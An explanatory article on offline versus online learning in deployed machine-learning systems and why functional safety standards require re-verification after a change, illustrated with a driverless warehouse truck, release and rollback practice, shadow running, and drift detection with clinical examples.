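# Offline and online learning in deployed AI systems, and why functional safety requires re-verification after a change

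## The two kinds of learning and the basics of functional safety

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data. A training procedure adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the examples in the data. Training can stop when the system goes into service or continue while the system operates. This choice is mostly commercial for a film recommender, but for a system that steers a vehicle or shuts down a chemical reactor, it determines whether the results of tests run before start-up still apply to the running system.

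*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, distinguishes static, or offline, learning from dynamic, or online, learning. In offline learning, developers gather and analyse data while the operational system stays unchanged. In online learning, the system's control parameters change while it operates, so that it can adjust to its surroundings or improve its performance. Both kinds can use data from live operation, so a machine that logs data continuously may still learn offline. They differ in when newly learnt behaviour takes effect. In offline learning, it takes effect only through a release, an identified version that somebody has approved and put into service, and the model stays fixed between releases. In online learning, it takes effect during operation, without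 a release decision.

An online learner adjusts itself as it runs, whether or not it has a network connection, so even a sealed device with no antenna can be one. A machine that sends its recordings to a server over a company's wireless network is still an offline learner if it changes only when it receives a new release.

The IET concluded that where machine learning can affect safety, online learning is "not consistent with conventional functional safety standards". Any change to a safety-related system requires an impact assessment, then fresh verification and validation, before the system goes back into operation. A system that alters itself while running leaves no time for these steps, so it operates with parameters that nobody has checked, even though they may well be better than the old ones.

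This is not quite a ban, because the IET also advises engineers to manage dynamic learning in line with current guidelines, by assessing the impact before the change and revalidating the safety argument before the system returns to normal use. The exception leaves little room for online learning, since a system run this way has a release decision between its learning and its behaviour and is therefore no longer an online learner.

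ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from two international standards bodies, draws a finer distinction. The Bureau of Indian Standards reissued it as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). One table sorts uses of AI by how closely they bear on safety. It allows only offline learning for AI inside a safety-related system, for AI tools that help to develop one, and for AI outside the safety function that can influence it indirectly. Online learning is possible only where engineers have isolated the AI so that it has no effect on the safety function. The table is presented as an example, and a technical report is guidance, so manufacturers are not required to follow it. The rationale, which is close to the IET's, is that a model that keeps improving itself moves away from the behaviour that people rigorously tested.

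*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) is a research agenda for machines in which learned software controls physical equipment. It argues that certifying a snapshot taken before deployment suits such systems poorly, and that engineers should be able to maintain and re-establish assurance throughout a system's life. This criticism of certification is fair, but the agenda doesn't yet supply a replacement, since it lists rules for how evidence should evolve after a change among the things still to develop.

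### Hazards, risks and safety functions

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Industry committees base their own standards on it. The current edition dates from 2010. According to IEC (2026), voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

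In functional safety, harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving one-tonne truck. A hazardous event is an event that may result in harm, such as the truck rolling towards somebody in the aisle. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety engineers use "risk" more narrowly than managers, who often use it for any effect of uncertainty on their objectives, including good ones.

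Engineers reduce risk in a fixed order of preference. They first try to design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, and finally warn the user. Functional safety belongs to the middle step, because it is the part of safety that depends on protective devices working correctly. For example, a device that stops a truck helps only if it works when somebody is in the way, whereas rounding off the truck's sharp corners helps whether or not anything is switched on.

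The device's safety function is to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, to protect against a specific hazardous event. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats every element the function needs, including the power supply, as safety-related. A learned model anywhere in the chain between sensor and brake is therefore safety-related too, however small a part of the product it is.

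### Random and systematic failures

Hardware wears out, so a relay contact may weld shut or a memory chip may stop working. Engineers call these random failures. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of similar parts is steady enough to measure. HSE lists the usual defences as reliable parts, redundancy, automatic diagnostics and periodic proof tests.

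A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. Replacing the part with an identical one leaves the cause in place, so different defences are needed. HSE's list includes a properly managed lifecycle from specification to modification, independence between systems, and diversity, which means doing the same job with different technology.

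Software failures are systematic because a program does not wear out. Given the same inputs and the same internal state, a program and all its copies behave the same way, however old they are. If the program fails on some input, the fault was there when it shipped, but that input had not yet come up. A backup computer running the same program and receiving the same inputs will fail at the same moment as the main one. Software failures seem random because nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will occur.

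A frozen neural network mostly behaves like ordinary software. TR 5469 notes that AI models are often deterministic, though their output can look probabilistic in a complicated environment. The main difference is that a network's faults come from its data and training rather than from a line a programmer wrote, which makes them harder to find by reading the code.

The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. It nevertheless lets a manufacturer claim that a safety function meets its numerical target if the manufacturer has met all the requirements in the standard. For software, the claim therefore rests largely on how people specified, reviewed, tested and documented it. A parameter update that bypasses this work removes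 the basis for the claim, even if the update is an improvement.

### Safety integrity levels

The numerical targets come in four grades called safety integrity levels, or SILs, from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4, the most demanding. Each grade's target is expressed on one of two scales, depending on how often the equipment needs the safety function. HSE puts the boundary at one demand a year. A function needed no more often than that operates in low demand mode, and engineers measure the probability that it fails when needed. A function needed more often operates in high demand or continuous mode, and engineers measure its dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave it unable to do its job.

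| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, explains the low demand column as allowing at most one dangerous failure in 100 demands at SIL 2 and at most one in 1,000 at SIL 3.

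Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the two scales exist because failures lead to hazards differently in the two modes. In low demand mode, a demand has to coincide with a failure to respond, so the hazard rate is roughly the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. Suppose a reactor needs its emergency shutdown once in five years, and its owner can tolerate one unprotected event in 1,000 years. The probability of failure on demand can then be at most 0.001 divided by 0.2, or 0.005, which is SIL 2. In continuous mode, the equipment depends on the function all the time, so each dangerous failure creates the hazard directly and the hazard rate equals the rate of dangerous failures.

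The IEC draft sets no target below the lower limits of SIL 4, which are 10⁻⁵ on demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety-related system, on the grounds that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better. A SIL applies to a complete safety function. Engineers can use the standard on a component or a tool, but this does not give that part a final SIL, so the phrase "a SIL 2 neural network" is imprecise.

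### Verification, validation and the safety case

Verification checks that something meets its specified requirements, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. The IET phrases them as "have we built it right?" and "have we built the right thing?", and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes much the same distinction. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, a distance sensor may meet its accuracy requirement in a building where that requirement is wrong, because people there walk out from behind racks closer than anyone had assumed. Re-verification and revalidation repeat these checks after a change.

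Machine-learning practitioners use "validation" in a much narrower sense. They divide their data into one part for training, one for comparing candidate models and tuning their settings, and one for the final test, and they call the second part the validation set. TR 5469 uses the word this way in one of its tables, although the document is about functional safety. The IET adds to the confusion by calling the tuning data "verification data". A good score on a validation set is useful during development, but it is not validation in the safety engineer's sense. Anyone reading both literatures has to check each time which sense the writer means.

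The results of this work go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The IEC draft mentions a safety case as one way to demonstrate conformity, and ties the argument to the intended operational environment. According to the National Academies, UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning to support each claim in the argument. Much of that evidence comes from tests on a particular version of the system. If the version changes, someone has to work out which results still apply, which is the purpose of the impact analysis at the start of a modification procedure.

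### A driverless warehouse truck

TR 5469 includes a simple worked example of a driverless vehicle that carries materials around an industrial warehouse. Its designers split the vehicle's functions into two parts. The first part handles the transport job. It receives tasks and updates by radio from a fleet management system, locates the vehicle and plans its route. The second part handles safety, with functions such as an emergency stop and a speed limit. The example assumes that designers have isolated the safety part from the transport part.

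The protective stop is the only safety function that uses machine learning. Cameras around the truck feed images to a neural network, which turns them into a depth image that records the distance to each point. Conventional software converts the depth image into a three-dimensional view of the scene and checks it for a safety violation, such as a person too close to the truck's path. If it finds one, it sends a stop signal to the motor. The drafters consider existing standards able to cover everything except the network and its depth image. They place the network in their Class II, for AI that existing standards cover only in part and that needs additional methods. The IEC draft allows Class II software only in combination with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still in preparation in 2026. Comments on a committee draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence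 — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed that April.

This example assumes that the protective stop has to meet SIL 2 and that the fleet has 1,000 trucks, all running around the clock on the same release. These assumptions don't come from TR 5469. People cross a truck's path far more often than once a year, so the hourly scale applies, and SIL 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The fleet runs 8.76 million hours a year, so it would have just under nine dangerous failures a year at the top of the SIL 2 band and just under one at the bottom. A dangerous failure can cause an injury only if someone is in front of the truck at the time.

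Worn hardware might cause nine failures spread across 1,000 trucks over a year. But if the depth network estimates the distance to a person in a reflective jacket incorrectly, all 1,000 trucks have that error from the day the release goes out.

Under offline learning, the trucks record such cases and send them to the manufacturer, where engineers retrain the network, test it and decide whether to release it. Until they release it, every truck keeps the flawed network, which the engineers know. Under online learning, each truck would adjust its own depth network while working, using an algorithm its makers chose. Within a week the fleet could be running 1,000 different networks, none of them the tested version. Some would probably handle reflective jackets better, but nobody could say which ones or what else had changed.

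The job side has no part in stopping the truck, but it can still affect safety if it learns online. A route planner might find that the quickest way to the loading dock runs past the canteen. The trucks would then meet more people, and the protective stop would have to act more often. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand rate on a safety system as its example of indirect influence, so under its table the route planner, too, may learn only offline.

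## How a learned change reaches a running system

The trucks' depth network will keep misjudging reflective jackets until somebody changes its parameters or it can change them itself. An offline change usually takes weeks, and most of the work happens away from the trucks. An online change can happen on the truck's own computer in a fraction of a second, while the truck is moving.

### From a logged case to a release

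A truck first has to record the case. Its cameras produce far more images than it can store or send, so the manufacturer decides what triggers a recording, such as an emergency stop or a disagreement between the depth network and another sensor. This limits what the next version can learn. If the network overestimates a person's distance and no other sensor disagrees, the manufacturer never gets the image.

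Engineers then select images and label each one with the correct answer. For a depth network, the correct answer is a set of distances, which might come from a laser scanner. Labels can be much less detailed. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots that share one learned controller, human operators only marked each attempt at a task as a success or a failure.

Training adjusts the parameters of a copy of the network. Training on the jacket images alone would be quick, but the network would tend to lose some of its earlier abilities, which researchers call forgetting. Retraining on all the old data plus the new avoids this, if the old data still exist. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied maintenance models at Bosch, where 25 product configurations came into use over five years and the machines generate too much sensor data to keep.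 Continual learning methods, which train on new data while protecting performance on the old, cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Continual learning can also be done offline. For example, a factory can update a model this way every month and test and approve each version before using it.

Next, the engineers test the new network on data it has not seen, including many scenes without jackets. They also freeze its parameters and convert it into the form that the truck's computer runs. Conversion often rounds the parameters to save memory and time. Rounding changes the outputs slightly, so the final tests have to use the converted file.

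After those tests, the manufacturer digitally signs the file with a secret key so that the truck can confirm it has the file that was tested. The truck checks the signature with the matching public key and rejects the file if the check fails. A valid signature shows that the file came from the key's holder and hasn't been altered since it was signed, but it doesn't show that the network performs well.

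Trucks normally install a new version while parked, and a few trucks usually get it before the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book on systems that learn from rewards, lists several checks to complete before full release. Engineers test the model on held-out scenarios, stress it in a simulator, replay real operation in a digital twin (a simulated copy of the actual system) and run the model in shadow mode. They then make a limited release, followed by a full release only after they have tested monitoring and rollback.

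Rollback means returning to the previous version, which must have been kept. The old network file alone may not be enough, because a model depends on the data processing around it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on the software development lifecycle, therefore treats the whole configuration as the unit of rollback. If the new truck release also changed how the software crops camera images, reinstalling only the old network would create a combination that nobody had tested.

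### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new model receives live inputs and computes outputs, but nothing acts on the outputs. The old depth network keeps control of the truck's brake while the new one processes the same images, and the truck records where the two disagree. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla describes shadow running in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, where features "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls". The company compares the results with its existing driver assistance system and with how the drivers drove.

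Shadow running can find faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment that looked for regressions, things a new version does worse than the old one, in upgrades to robot software components. Tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment, found 60% of the regressions detected. The other 40% appeared only in shadow running, including every case of unstable retrying, which occurred only under live timing. These percentages depend on the mix of faults in that experiment, so they can't be used to estimate how many faults a sandbox would miss on a truck.

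A shadow model never affects what happens next, which limits what engineers can learn from it. If the new network would have stopped the truck two metres earlier, the next image still comes from a moving truck under the old network's control, so engineers can't see how the new network would have handled the scene from a standstill. Shadow running can compare thousands of single decisions, but it can't test a whole drive. Shadow running also takes up computing time, and if the second network slows the first, the test makes the truck less safe.

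People can also break the separation. *Dynamic AI-Enabled Computerized Systems for GMP Usage* (Müller, Keine and colleagues, 2026) describes a plastic syringe production line where a learning tool at first ran in parallel with the existing process. The tool recommended machine settings but could not apply them. However, the process expert could see the recommendations and was free to follow them, so this was closer to a trial of the tool's advice than to a pure shadow run.

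### The online loop

While it runs, an online learner repeatedly observes an input, makes a prediction, acts on it, obtains an error or a reward, and updates its parameters. It then processes the next input with slightly different parameters.

Obtaining the error is often the hard part. Müller and colleagues point out that these designs are generally feasible only if retraining needs no outside information. A truck's brake controller meets this condition because it predicts how quickly the truck will slow, and wheel sensors measure the result just afterward. The depth network mostly doesn't meet it, because the truck has no independent measurement of the person's distance.

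The simplest update is the gradient step:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the current parameters and θ′ the new ones. The loss, L(θ), measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. The step size, η, is a small positive number. Subtracting the gradient moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss.

A brake model might have a single parameter, the deceleration at full braking, currently set to 4 m/s². At half braking the model predicts 2 m/s², but the sensors measure 1.6, perhaps because the floor is wet. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is minus the brake setting times the error, or −0.5 × (1.6 − 2) = 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter falls from 4 to 3.98.

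Offline training can use exactly the same formula, often millions of times over, on a copy of the model.

Control engineers often use recursive least squares instead, which calculates the size of each step from the data. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, write it in this form:

Rₖ₊₁ = λRₖ + φₖᵀφₖ

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + Rₖ₊₁⁻¹φₖᵀ(yₖ − φₖθₖ)

The subscript k counts the measurements. On the truck, yₖ is the measured deceleration and φₖ, called the regressor, is the brake setting. With several parameters, φₖ becomes a row of known numbers, and φₖᵀ is the same row written as a column. θₖ is the estimate before the update, so φₖθₖ is the prediction and the bracket holds the error. Rₖ, the information matrix, measures how much information the past data contain about the parameters. The update uses Rₖ₊₁⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix's updated value, so a new error changes the estimate less when there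 is more evidence.

The forgetting factor, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of old measurements at every step. With λ at 0.95, a measurement loses half its weight after about 14 more have arrived. *A Tutorial on Linear Least Square Estimation* (2022) also allows λ to equal 1, so that every measurement counts equally. The estimate then hardly changes once there is a lot of data, which is a problem if the brakes are wearing out.

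For the one-parameter brake model, R is a single number. If the truck always brakes at half strength, R settles at 0.5² ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 5, and the error in the example moves the estimate from 4 to 3.96. If the truck then drives for 100 measurements without braking, the learner keeps forgetting old evidence but receives no new evidence, so R shrinks to about 0.03. The same error would then move the estimate from 4 to 3.28, most of the way to the 3.2 that this one reading implies. Engineers call this covariance wind-up, and it is one way such a learner can become unstable.

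Some learners receive a reward instead of a correct answer. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes one in Cursor, a code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its average reward by suggesting an edit only when p is above 25%.

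The company's update method is valid only for suggestions that the current model produced, so after each update the company has to deploy the new model to users to collect data for the next one. Deploying the model and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Because every training step includes a deployment, testing each version at length before release would slow the learning. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

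Online learners also need rollback. In its teaching material for developers, Google recommends monitoring constantly and being able to restore an earlier snapshot, in case a training job has a bug or the input data become corrupt. But a system that changes with every data point has no obvious version to return to. Müller and colleagues recommend setting interim versions and recording which one was active when the system prompted a decision. They concede that it may be impossible to trace fully how some designs behaved at a given time.

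### Arrangements between the two

Many systems fall between a yearly release and a parameter that changes with every measurement. A common arrangement is scheduled retraining with automatic installation. The trigger may be the date, the amount of new data or a drop in measured performance. According to *AI Application Operations* (2026), the decision to move a new model towards service may lie with people or depend on automatic checks against agreed service levels. A check matters because it can reject a model that a timer would install.

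The syringe line moved on to automatic checks in its third stage. An updated model becomes a candidate for live use only if operation is within specification and the model improves on the quality indicators of earlier ones. Output rose by 5% over the whole case study, and the existing inspection of every syringe stayed in place. Cursor uses similar checks for Composer, its coding model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions into rewards, updating the model's parameters, and then running a set of regression tests. If the results are good, the company releases the new version, as often as every five hours.

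Some robot fleets have no such gate. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one controller on 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, packed shoes and made tea, juice and cocktails. A central computer trained the controller on the robots' successes and failures and on moments when people took over. Every 50 training steps it sent the updated controller to the whole fleet, and the published algorithm doesn't test an update before the robots use it. After about four hours the average score was 0.95. On the longer tasks the robots scored 0.91, against 0.79 for a version trained only on data collected beforehand. This was an experiment, but the results give companies a reason to want the same thing in shops.

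The 96-robot study used a similar loop, with cloud servers computing the robots' actions. Success at packaging a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. Those trials tested the finished controller, but the fleet had already been working with unfinished versions. Robots could be running different versions at the same time, so the servers included a version number in each reply.

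Adaptive control makes much smaller changes. The controller keeps its structure but adjusts a few gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to an error. It can adjust them directly or by estimating how the machine responds. *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* (2020) uses recursive least squares with forgetting to track a drone's changing dynamics. The algorithm updates only when the drone's motion provides useful information, which helps avoid wind-up.

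In test-time adaptation, a trained model adjusts part of itself to the inputs it receives, without being given the correct answers. A depth network might recalculate the averages it uses to normalise images when the truck drives from a sunny loading bay into a dim cold store. Other methods change the model's parameters to make its outputs more confident, which helps only as long as more confident outputs are also more accurate.

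Federated learning spreads training across a fleet. Each truck trains a copy of the network on its own images and sends only the parameter changes to a server, which averages them and returns the result. The images stay in the warehouse, whereas the 96 robots sent in complete recordings, about 1.58 gigabytes for each attempt at packaging a phone. Under either scheme the operator can test the new shared parameters before any machine uses them, but doesn't have to.

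Per-site calibration fits a machine to one building or production line. A technician may do it once, at installation, but newer products let the customer's staff do it repeatedly. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes robots that workers can teach by demonstration and correct on the spot. The Chinese company AgiBot has put a learning system on a pilot production line with the manufacturer Longcheer. Payne's *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics* (2025) reports that robots there can learn new skills within tens of minutes.

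AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, can change their behaviour while their weights (parameters) stay fixed. An agent may store notes on one task and read them before the next, or rewrite its own standing instructions. Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) describes agents that write programs for a robot, correct them using the results of running them, and keep memories and working programs for later. The system, built on models such as GPT-6 Astra, averaged a 91.1% success rate across eight physical handling tasks. The robot in such a system can behave differently from one week to the next even when the language model's weights are frozen.

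| Arrangement | What changes | How often | Who approves each change | Is the tested version still running? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline release | Any part of the model | Typically weeks to years | A responsible person | Yes |
| Scheduled retraining with automatic installation | Model parameters | On a timer, or after a set amount of data | Nobody, or an automatic check | Only if a check can block installation |
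| Adaptive control gains | A few numbers in a controller | Up to many times a second | Nobody | Only if engineers verified the whole range |
| Online reinforcement learning | The parameters that choose actions | From every few training steps to every few hours | Often nobody | No, unless each version has to pass a test |
| Test-time adaptation | Usually a small part of the model | With each input or batch of inputs | Nobody | No |
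| Federated learning | Parameters shared by a fleet | After each round of averaging | The operator, or nobody | Only if the operator tests the average first |
| Per-site calibration | Settings or skills at one site | At installation, or at each correction | A technician or worker | Only if somebody tests the result |
| Agent with a memory | Notes, programs or instructions | After any task | Often nobody | The language model is; the whole system isn't |

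### A working test for online learning

A system is learning online, whatever its maker calls it, if its response to the same input can change without a release decision. This test, based on the IET's distinction, sorts most of these cases.

Many language models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce two different answers without any learning. For such a system, "response" has to mean all the possible answers and how likely each one is. A release decision has to concern a particular version, come after that version's tests, and leave open the option of rejecting it.

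That definition lets a computer program take the decision, which not everyone would accept. Müller and colleagues call a design static only if people verify each new version, so they would class Composer as dynamic. Under the working test, Composer learns offline despite its "real-time" label, because each version passes its tests before users get it and then stays fixed until the next. The working test seems more useful because it separates systems by whether anyone can test the running version. An automatic gate still isn't enough for a safety function, which also needs an impact analysis and revalidation.

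Wang's robots were learning online, since their controller changed every 50 training steps with no decision between updates. AgiBot's production line is learning offline, though very quickly, if somebody tests the new skill and locks it after those tens of minutes and before production resumes, but online if the robot keeps adjusting during production. A worker who corrects a robot on the spot has approved at most one movement, and hasn't tested how the robot will now respond to everything else. When the computing happens in the cloud, a robot's behaviour can change without anyone installing anything on it, so changes on the servers have to be considered too.

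The hardest case is the Kalman filter, a standard method that engineers have accepted for decades. The filter estimates the truck's position by predicting where the truck should be and then correcting that prediction with a new measurement. The same measurement can produce a different estimate, and a different steering command, depending on the filter's previous estimate. Taken literally, the working test classifies this as online learning, though hardly any engineer would call it that.

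The same equations can track a truck and learn how well its brakes work, so the mathematics doesn't cleanly separate a filter that tracks the world from a learner that changes its own rules. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Developed from Recursive Least Squares Forgetting Algorithms*, show that recursive least squares is a special case of the Kalman filter, with or without forgetting. The filter estimates the learner's parameters instead of the truck's position. Forgetting is equivalent to assuming that the parameters wander at random, which adds about 5% to the filter's uncertainty at each step when the forgetting factor λ is 0.95.

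The two cases differ in how much the engineers verified before release. The position estimate has a known meaning and known limits, since the truck must be somewhere in the building. Engineers can check the filter and the steering over that whole range, and their approval covers a truck in any aisle. The position then counts as part of the input. The system always responds the same way to the same measurement, previous estimate and uncertainty, and only a release can change how it responds.

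An adaptive brake controller could qualify on the same terms. Its designers might keep the estimated deceleration between 2 and 5 m/s², limit how fast the estimate can change, and verify that the truck stops in time whenever the estimate stays within these limits. Checking a set of fixed values would not be enough, because the estimate and the braking affect each other. This is demanding but possible with one parameter. A depth network has millions of parameters, and calling them "state" would not help to verify all the values they could take.

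By the same reasoning, an agent that writes notes to a memory is an online learner unless its operator clears the memory before each task or admits only entries that somebody has tested and approved. The agent's language model and its procedure for reading the notes are fixed, but the notes could contain almost anything, so no test can cover all the possibilities.

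## Why a frozen model can become less safe over time

Freezing a model keeps the tested version in service, but its test results go out of date when the operating conditions change. Engineers tested the truck's depth network with particular cameras, in particular buildings and at particular truck speeds, and all of these can change. Outdated test results are the main reason for changing a deployed model.

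### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift is a change in a model's inputs relative to those it was trained on. For example, the truck's manufacturer may switch to a camera with a slightly wider lens, or the warehouse may replace its yellow lamps with white ones. The new images differ from the training images, so the network may estimate distances less accurately, even though the actual distances have not changed.

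Data drift can happen without any new kind of image. As the National Academies point out, training tends to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain accuracy on common ones, so errors increase when rare cases become common. Suppose the depth network misjudges one in 1,000 people wearing reflective jackets and one in 100,000 people without them. If 2% of people wear the jackets, it misjudges about three people in 100,000. If the site then makes the jackets compulsory, the error rate rises to 100 in 100,000.

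Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct output. TR 5469, as reissued by the Bureau of Indian Standards, gives the example of a machine that runs faster than its model allows for, which makes the old safety margin too small. A truck's braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At a deceleration of 4 m/s², a truck needs 0.5 metres to stop from 2 m/s and 1.1 metres from 3 m/s, not counting reaction time. If a person stands one metre ahead, the image is the same at both speeds, but only the slower truck can stop in time.

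The speed change does not affect the depth network, because the correct distances are the same as before. The error is in the conventional software that compares those distances with a fixed margin, where an engineer can find it and fix it by changing one number. If the designers had trained a single network to produce the stop signal directly from the image, the old margin would be spread across its parameters, and only retraining could correct it.

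*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes data drift as a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, and concept drift as a change in P(Y | X), the distribution of correct outputs for a given input. Both can happen at once.

An impact analysis can address the consequences of a planned change, such as a new camera or a higher speed limit, before anyone makes it. Engineers also need ways to detect drift during operation, because some changes are unplanned, such as a lens yellowing or the low winter sun shining through the loading doors.

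### Detecting drift

One method compares live inputs with training inputs, which requires no correct answers. The population stability index (PSI) divides a variable's range into bins and compares the share of readings in each:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of training readings in bin i and pᵢ is the share of live readings. If half the training images were bright and 80% of the live ones are, the index is 0.42. The index is zero when the distributions are identical, and engineers often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes similar comparisons for 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, with alerts when images arrive from a new scanner model. Such tests can detect that the inputs have changed, but not whether the outputs have become worse.

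When the correct answers become available, engineers can track the model's errors directly. Sadeghian and colleagues list several standard detectors, including DDM, which compares the current error rate with the lowest rate so far. Another, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and shortens it when two parts of the window differ significantly.

Engineers can also monitor the model's confidence, as *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends. A fall in average confidence can reveal unfamiliar inputs, but a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The National Academies explain that networks learn to represent only the features they needed in training, so they may process a new object that differs in some other feature as if it were familiar.

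The truck can use a detector called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Suppose it parks at a charging dock three times a day and estimates the distance to a board exactly three metres away. In acceptance tests, the errors averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 2 cm. Dividing each new error by 2 cm gives a standardised error, zₜ, which the detector adds to a running sum:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

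The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, h. A second sum, with the sign of zₜ reversed, detects estimates that are too short. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends setting k to half the shift the engineer wants to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. A common choice for h is 5.

If every estimate is 2 cm too long, the sum rises by 0.5 with each reading and exceeds 5 at the eleventh. A single estimate that is 6 cm too long adds 2.5, but five error-free readings bring the sum back to zero. Real readings scatter, so the delay varies. JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives the average delays for this design and for a Shewhart chart. A Shewhart chart judges each reading separately and typically raises an alarm when one is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

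| Shift in the truck's distance estimates | CUSUM: average readings before an alarm | Time at three readings a day | Shewhart chart: average readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 155 days | 370 |
| 0.5 cm | 139 | 46 days | 281 |
| 1 cm | 38 | 13 days | 155 |
| 2 cm | 10.4 | 3.5 days | 44 |

If each truck had one false alarm every five months, a fleet of 1,000 trucks would have six or seven a day. Raising h would reduce the false alarms but lengthen the delays. Averaging the readings across the fleet would reveal a shared fault sooner, but could hide a fault in one truck's camera. The detector also tests the network on a single board at one distance, so it can't detect a problem with reflective jackets.

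### Why dangerous drift is hard to see

Engineers get a true distance at the dock three times a day, but they get none in the aisles. There they would have to count dangerous failures, which are rare by design. A site with 20 trucks running around the clock accumulates about 175,000 truck-hours a year. At the upper limit for SIL 2, one dangerous failure per million hours, it would have one failure every 5.7 years. If drift made the protective stop ten times worse, the site would have one about every seven months. Engineers would need more than a year to see a few failures even if they noticed every one, and they would miss most of them because nobody was in front of the truck.

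Data from the whole fleet help only if the whole fleet is affected. If those 20 trucks began failing ten times as often and the other 980 stayed the same, the fleet's expected total would rise from about nine failures a year to about ten. In medicine, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), average performance can likewise hide a decline in particular groups of patients, and serious harm may already have occurred by the time clinicians notice.

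Correct answers can also arrive late. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), a study of four hospital systems, reports typical delays of one to three days for transfers to intensive care and two to eight weeks for confirmed diagnoses. Using the model can distort the answers too. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient recovers, the record shows no deterioration, so a correct alert looks like a false alarm.

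Sometimes operators never get the correct answers to compare with a model's outputs. Hospitals usually audit X-ray reports by looking for discrepancies between readers, but they cannot do this when software is the only reader of normal chest X-rays. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal. A truck manufacturer could similarly fit laser scanners to a few trucks to check its software, though a small sample would seldom catch a fault that occurs once in a million hours.

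### How frozen models have aged in service

Kopanitsa followed the four systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models, their decision thresholds or their intended use. The smallest system made 68,000 predictions and the largest 1.24 million. The measures included AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, and the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 usually means that the high predicted risks are too high and the low ones too low.

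| System | AUROC before deployment, in the first six months, and later | Calibration slope in the same periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

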